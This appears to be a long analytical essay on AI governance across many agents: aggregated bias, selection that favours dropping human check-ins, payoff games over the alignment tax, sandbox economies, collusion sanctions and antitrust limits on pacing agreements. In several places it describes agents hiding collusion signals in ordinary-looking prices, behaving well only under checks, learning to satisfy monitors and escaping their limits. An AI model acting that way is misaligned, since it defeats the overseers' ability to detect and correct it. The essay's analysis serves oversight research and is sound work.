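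The calculation assumes that errors add up, as withdrawals from a reservoir do, that all the agents share the same bias, that nobody corrects the total along the way, and that the noise is independent. If the agents had biases in different directions, these would cancel out like noise. Independence is doubtful for copies of the same model. If the correlation between any two agents' noise is only 0.01, the variance of the average never falls below 0.01, and bias never exceeds about 1% of the squared error however many agents there are. Bias being such a small share of the error would not be reassuring, because correlated noise means that many agents make the same mistake at the same time.

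A million agents with a bias of 0.01 still take only 0.01 each on average, and whether this matters depends on how long it continues. If people lose 1% of their remaining farmland every year, they have about 37% of it left after a century, though they would surely notice the loss long before then. In RobertM's example, the bias is so small that it would take a billion independent agents for the bias to equal the noise in their average. Aggregation can't by itself turn a negligible bias into a catastrophe, although it can reveal a direction in behaviour that looked random.

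### How competition can create a direction

The agents in that calculation all start with a small bias, but selection can produce a trend even if they have none. Critch suggests in his post that competitive pressure selects for companies and software that produce things faster. Suppose that, by chance, half the companies in an industry adopt AI systems that spend time consulting people, and these companies grow by 5% a year. The other half adopt systems that don't, and they grow by 10%. After 50 years, the companies that don't consult people have about 91% of the industry, up from 50%, although no system changed its behaviour or aimed for this result.

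Selection works only if the differences between systems last. If every system decided at random each day whether to consult people, all the companies would grow at about the same rate, and selection would not favor any of them. Pure incoherence therefore protects against selection as well as scheming. But companies have a strong reason to remove it, because they want to keep whatever worked. El and Zou's training did this on a small scale by turning chance differences between winning and losing messages into lasting habits.

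### Whether anyone would trust unreliable systems

The strongest case for optimism is that nearly every scenario in the table needs AI systems that work reliably, and people may never hand an economy to systems that don't. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Over two years, accuracy improved rapidly but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks.

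Consistency was a particular weakness. When the researchers ran each task five times, agents that solved a task once often failed to solve it again. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. The newest models did break fewer rules and estimate their chances of success more accurately. But Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be "an unacceptable autonomous system".

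Running a company seems to be harder still. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, a Princeton University test in which AI agents manage a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Most of the models went broke, and a simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all of them. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports another test, in which the best system as of mid-2026, based on Claude Opus 4.6, had an automation rate of 4.17%. A researcher on that study said agents could do parts of the tasks but couldn't reliably complete them. Companies have released stronger models since, so these figures may already understate what agents can do.

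Unreliable agents cost more to use on long tasks. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* discusses a model in which an agent has the same risk of going wrong in every hour it works. If such an agent has an even chance of completing an 80-hour task, it has a 99% chance only on tasks of about 70 minutes. On a 400-hour task, it would need 32 attempts on average, and somebody would have to check them. The post argues that human checking is the main cost of complex tasks, so companies have reason to give AI short jobs and verify the results. The people who do this checking also keep some of the bargaining power they would lose through gradual disempowerment.

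This changes the game between the two boards, where a firm gains 1 point by dropping its check-ins. If an unsupervised AI's mistakes would lose the firm more than 1 point, the firm does better by keeping the check-ins, and both boards keep them without a treaty or a regulator. Unreliability then deters firms as a penalty would, but only if the firm itself bears the losses. A company whose software poisons a river may lose nothing, and a board that overestimates its software's reliability may drop the check-ins anyway.

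The protection also weakens as AI improves. Once better software reduces the expected cost of mistakes below 1 point, both boards drop their check-ins again. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* predicts that the safety margin will collapse if agents learn continuously and stay coherent over long tasks, as people do. AI companies are working towards this because customers will pay for an agent that can finish a long job. Sohl-Dickstein points out that these companies aim to reduce the total amount of error, not to change the mixture of bias and variance. But the total matters a great deal for the Production Web, because an AI system that makes few mistakes in production, and has no training to care about anything else, could run the economy reliably and still ruin the people in it.

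Competition might also push companies to automate before their systems can sustain an economy without people. The Production Web would then probably break down before it used up the last farmland, because its machines would fail and nobody could repair them. Humanity would be more likely to survive this than the ending Critch describes. The breakdown could still be a disaster for people who relied on those machines for food, and Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as existential if survivors permanently lose the capacity to rebuild.

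## What each classification implies for research, governance and institutions

The unreliability of AI agents gives people some protection from these catastrophes, but companies are working to make agents reliable, so someone will have to prevent the catastrophes on purpose. Who should do so seems to depend on the classification. Alignment researchers would prevent alignment failures, negotiators would prevent coordination failures by reaching agreements, and legislators would reduce structural risks by reforming institutions.

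This reasoning works only if the label identifies the sole cause, if removing that cause is the easiest way to prevent the harm, and if the matching profession knows how to remove it. The cases so far often fail to meet one of these conditions. Christiano called his story an alignment failure, but he thought a sufficiently competent world government could have averted it. In the sepsis experiment, the most reliable remedy was to reorganize the team without changing the models. Engineers can also end a coordination failure that negotiation has not resolved.

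### Cheaper oversight and enforced penalties

In the game between two boards, each firm gains 1 point by dropping its check-ins with its automated chief executive, whatever its rival does. That point is the firm's alignment tax. A penalty can outweigh the tax, and research can reduce the tax itself. Suppose a new tool that lets directors review a month of decisions in an hour is worth 1.5 points to any firm that keeps its check-ins. The table compares this tool with other changes. The middle columns show one firm's payoff for each combination of choices, and the last column shows what each firm gets once both have chosen.

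| Change | Keeps, rival keeps | Drops, rival keeps | Keeps, rival drops | Drops, rival drops | Result for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both drop and get 2 |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Both keep and get 3 |
| Check-ins cheaper by 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | Both keep and get 4.5 |
| Penalty of 0.6 | 3 | 3.4 | 1 | 1.4 | Both drop and get 1.4 |
| Check-ins cheaper by 0.6 | 3.6 | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | Both drop and get 2 |
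| Both changes of 0.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Both keep and get 3.6 |
| Unsupervised system better by 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Both drop and get 3 |

The tool and the larger penalty both lead the firms to keep their check-ins, but the tool leaves them better off. It also needs no inspectors, and it works in countries that would never sign a treaty. But governments can impose the penalty before anyone has invented the tool.

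Two measures that are too weak alone can work together. A penalty of 0.6 alone makes matters worse, because both firms still drop their check-ins and also pay the fine. A saving of 0.6 on check-ins alone changes nothing. Together the measures total 1.2 points, which outweighs the 1 point that a firm gains by dropping its check-ins. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the saving reduces the necessary fine from just over 4 points to just over 1.6.

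The last row represents research that improves the unsupervised system. Both firms still drop their check-ins, but this is no longer a coordination failure, because each now gets as much as if both had kept them.

Critch expected companies to deploy a system once its reliability passed a threshold, so better alignment methods could lead them to deploy sooner. A company that saves a month on oversight, for example, might use that month to launch earlier. Critch agreed that better alignment would help for any given deployment date and would complement better methods of cooperation.

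### Where another researcher would help most

Critch and Christiano both valued alignment and coordination, but they gave new researchers different advice. Critch recommended work on learning among several agents, on fairness and transparency, and on social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. His main reason was that technology companies want systems that follow instructions, so they will pay for single-single alignment themselves. He said he would reconsider if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to achieve it. His advice was for newcomers, especially people who would otherwise make AI more capable. He was not asking alignment researchers to change fields, and he told Christiano more than once that he did not want him to quit.

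A simple model shows why this argument is attractive. Suppose progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, and 20 times as many people work on alignment as on cooperation among AI systems. A newcomer then adds about 20 times as much progress by working on cooperation as by working on alignment. Alignment is the better choice only if a unit of progress on it reduces the risk more than 20 times as much as a unit of progress on cooperation.

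Christiano's objections are about how much a given amount of progress would help. He pointed out that the companies in Critch's story try hard but fail to make their systems do what the companies want. He also doubted that most of the technical work Critch favoured would help much. He thought coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would be very similar to coordination among people, so improving existing institutions would generally help more than research on multi-agent learning or computational social choice.

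Critch replied that a technical idea can change how people cooperate, and gave self-executing blockchain contracts as a modest example. But better tools for cooperation may help the wrong parties cooperate. In version 1d of his own story, the runaway organizations make their deals through such contracts.

Shulman, who thought coordination mattered most while humans were still developing AI, also argued that aligned AI systems could do the research on multi-agent learning themselves once they were clever enough.

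This is persuasive for research whose results nobody needs until such machines arrive, but less so for the groups of agents that companies already use, which are too weak to design good institutions for themselves. For example, the teams in the sepsis experiment failed to organize themselves safely. But the remedy was ordinary management, with one agent in charge of safety, which fits Christiano's view that lessons from human institutions carry over.

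Another participant thought the dispute might depend on whether people could stay safe through constant vigilance. If AI systems honestly pursue a slightly wrong measure of success, good institutions and monitoring might contain them for a long time. On this reading, Critch thinks vigilance is sometimes more realistic than fixing the original misalignment, while Christiano thinks fixing it is nearly always easier. Vigilance fails in Christiano's story because the systems learn to satisfy the checks.

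### Who takes responsibility for structural risks

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, classifying some risks as structural helped decide who would work on them. Shah and colleagues left these risks out of the plan because addressing them would require new norms and institutions, and because each might need its own approach. They called technical solutions "only half of the picture" and wanted wider agreement on standards, so that competition would not start a race to the bottom on safety.

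They also expected their technical work to help whoever takes on the other half. If developers can train a model to meet almost any target, regulators can impose rules that are hard to state precisely. For instance, a regulator could require pricing software not to help sustain a cartel, without listing every suspicious pattern of prices.

A technical team can reasonably leave treaties to other people. But if every developer does this, each can carry out its whole plan while the competition between them continues. Governments might step in, but no solution will work unless the developers, as the ones competing, change what they do.

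The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, held developers and governance bodies largely responsible for AI risks. They rated the risks anonymously in late 2025, read each other's reasons and revised their answers over three rounds. The study defines responsibility by who is able to reduce a risk, who ought to, and whose inaction allows the harm. A high responsibility rating therefore doesn't show whether the experts thought developers had caused the problem or were merely best placed to solve it.

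The experts rated competitive dynamics and dangerous AI capabilities the most severe of the 24 risks, with both scoring 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. If companies and governments carried on as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. These figures are averages of personal judgements. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions, all far short of extinction. The study's definition of competitive dynamics covers companies and states that race to develop and use AI, but not an automated economy that no longer needs people.

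The experts seem to have thought the risk from competitive dynamics was fairly treatable. In a scenario with pragmatic safety measures, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, including power centralization but not competitive dynamics. Remedies for competition could make power centralization worse, since an agreement among a few companies or governments might slow the race but leave power concentrated in the hands of those who enforce it.

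### Designs for governing groups of agents

Critch predicted in 2021 that researchers concerned about extinction would neglect problems involving many people and many AI systems for another three to five years. Around the end of that period, several groups published designs for governing populations of agents. One design, from Google DeepMind, shares an author with the safety plan that had left structural risks aside.

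*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, might first appear as a patchwork of specialized agents that are general only as a group. Most safety research assumes it will be a single system. Developers who tested each agent in a patchwork separately could miss the abilities that matter most. The paper proposes having agents do business in sandbox economies, which are markets partly or wholly separated from the ordinary economy. Market rules would govern the agents' transactions, and auditors, reputation systems and overseers would watch for dangers that no single agent creates.

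It is difficult to decide how far to separate the two economies. According to *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a completely sealed sandbox would be useless, while a permeable one could spread its crises to everyone else. One possibility is a virtual currency that agents can exchange for a budget of real-world actions. Whoever runs the sandbox could limit the exchange, as some governments limit how much money leaves the country.

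In the Production Web, a limit of this kind on purchases of farmland and water would apply at the point when the companies start to harm people. But companies would have reason to move to whichever sandbox had the loosest limits, as they move between countries in version 1c. The design therefore needs an agreement among the people who run the sandboxes.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *Institutional AI*. They doubt that training alone can keep agents aligned, because agents may acquire goals their developers did not intend, ignore their safety training under pressure, or drift into collusion after passing every individual test. They propose treating alignment partly as mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to make self-interested parties behave as the designer wants. Their main tool is a governance graph, which specifies who may act, what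 monitors can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how to record and review the evidence. Rewards and sanctions applied while the agents are running then make compliance the option that serves them best.

*Institutional AI* sets out the theory, and a companion paper applies it to collusion in a Cournot market, where each seller chooses how much to sell and the total determines the price. The sanctions must deter collusion even though it is profitable. Suppose two agents sell a product that costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. If they compete, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. If they collude, each sells 3 units at a price of 6 and earns 18. Collusion therefore gains the sellers 4 in total and costs buyers 14.

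An expected penalty above 2 per round makes collusion unprofitable. If the monitor catches colluding agents in one round out of five, the fine must exceed 10. If it also wrongly fines honest agents in one round out of ten, the fine must exceed 20, because colluding then raises an agent's chance of being fined by only one in ten. If it fines honest and colluding agents equally often, no fine will deter collusion.

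The scheme therefore depends on telling collusion from competition, and Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents can hide signals in ordinary-looking prices or product descriptions. Constant monitoring has an advantage over testing before release, because an agent that behaves well only when people are checking would have to behave well all the time. The research on simulated markets that *Agentic Microphysics* cites also gives enforced rules some support.

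Enforcement gets harder when the agents belong to different organizations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much authority the agents share. An insurer that processes claims with its own agents can change or stop any of them. Companies whose agents interact in a shared marketplace must rely on rules they have agreed on, and their interests may conflict. The open internet has no central authority, so any control there depends on public infrastructure and collective action.

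The framework is meant to show companies where their control ends and governments which risks no existing body can deal with. The Production Web belongs to the third setting, where a careful company can do least. Reid and colleagues also set aside cases in which human principals break rules they have agreed to, such as a board that promises to keep its check-ins and then drops them. Even a very good system for governing agents would therefore leave the problem between the boards unsolved.

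### The proposal to pace the frontier

The leaders of several AI companies tried to deal with that problem in 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, he argued that companies were using AI to build better AI so quickly that safety research could not keep up, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined his call the same day.

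Amodei proposed starting with independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees, followed by coordination among companies and then among countries. The order makes sense because companies and countries have little reason to rely on a rival's promise to slow down if they can't check whether the rival is keeping it.

Coordination among companies soon ran into antitrust law, an obstacle Critch had mentioned in 2021. Holland & Knight warn that under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to limit output or slow innovation. Existing statutes only partly protect such cooperation. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026) reported on 20 September, in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*,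 that four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements.

Current and former officials were skeptical of an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought that legitimate safety work did not need a waiver.

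Kanter may be right about much of that work, but the law does not clearly permit the kind of cooperation the two boards need. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement lets competitors share technical information about cyber threats. The statement does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Sharing information helps companies that don't know about a danger, but the two boards already know about theirs and lack only a binding agreement.

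Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat such an agreement. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thought the companies had made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down. Antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, so he would have emphasized shared safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output and that the law already protects them.

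Joint work on safety can go wrong. In Europe, carmakers that had collaborated on emissions-reduction technology also agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. The boards would be doing something similar if they agreed to drop their check-ins together.

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect large companies from newcomers, who could not afford to comply with the rules. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown could both remedy a dangerous race and be a form of collusion. Unlike German drivers, who got nothing in return when pricing algorithms raised petrol prices, customers who wait longer for better AI might get a lower risk of catastrophe. But a court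 can estimate the harm from the delay much more easily than the reduction in risk.

A law that applied to every company would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies wouldn't have to make a deal with each other. Amodei thought regulation would be the most effective way to slow development, as it would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. Meanwhile, the legal position remained unclear. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether coordinated slowing needed special protection.

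### Slowing down alone

Anthropic then delayed its own work without an agreement. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment. He still rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

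This is a real example of a company choosing to accept an alignment tax. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As a rough estimate, a six-week delay would cut a team's chance of finishing first from 50% to 25% in Greenblatt's example, where neither team can be more than three months ahead. The true loss is probably smaller. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which would recover part of the lost time.

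Outsiders can't easily check even this much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The author still believes that the company delayed something, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. Products that were earning money kept coming out on schedule.

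Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. If all American companies waited equally long, none would fall behind another by complying. Chinese companies would not have to wait, and Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If the rule delayed each generation of models by the full 90 days, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. The delay should be shorter in practice, since researchers could do other work during the wait.

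*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, and a ban on training or releasing models whose abilities exceed what their safeguards can handle. OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by suggesting flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

A delay helps only if people use the time to fix something. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment turns out to be much harder than Amodei thinks, a delay of six weeks or 90 days would postpone the danger but do little to reduce it.

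### The White House accord

The only joint commitment the big American companies have signed concerns safety checks, not speed. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. The accord names no common auditor or standard way of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

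The accord now has some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would hire auditors and form internal teams by the end of the year. They would also have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date. A government task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI at about the same time, and the accord's text allows for the possibility that its measures will later become law.

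These checks could detect a company's agents escaping their limits, as OpenAI's did in July. They cover the first setting Reid and colleagues describe, in which one organization controls all the agents. They do not limit how fast companies develop AI or cover interactions between different companies' agents.

The accord also does little to change the game between the boards. It contains no penalty, so a company that skips an audit loses only some reputation. Repeated dealings can replace a penalty when each company can see what the others do and respond, but each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits. Unless the companies publish those reports, a board deciding whether to slow down will not know whether its rivals have slowed down.
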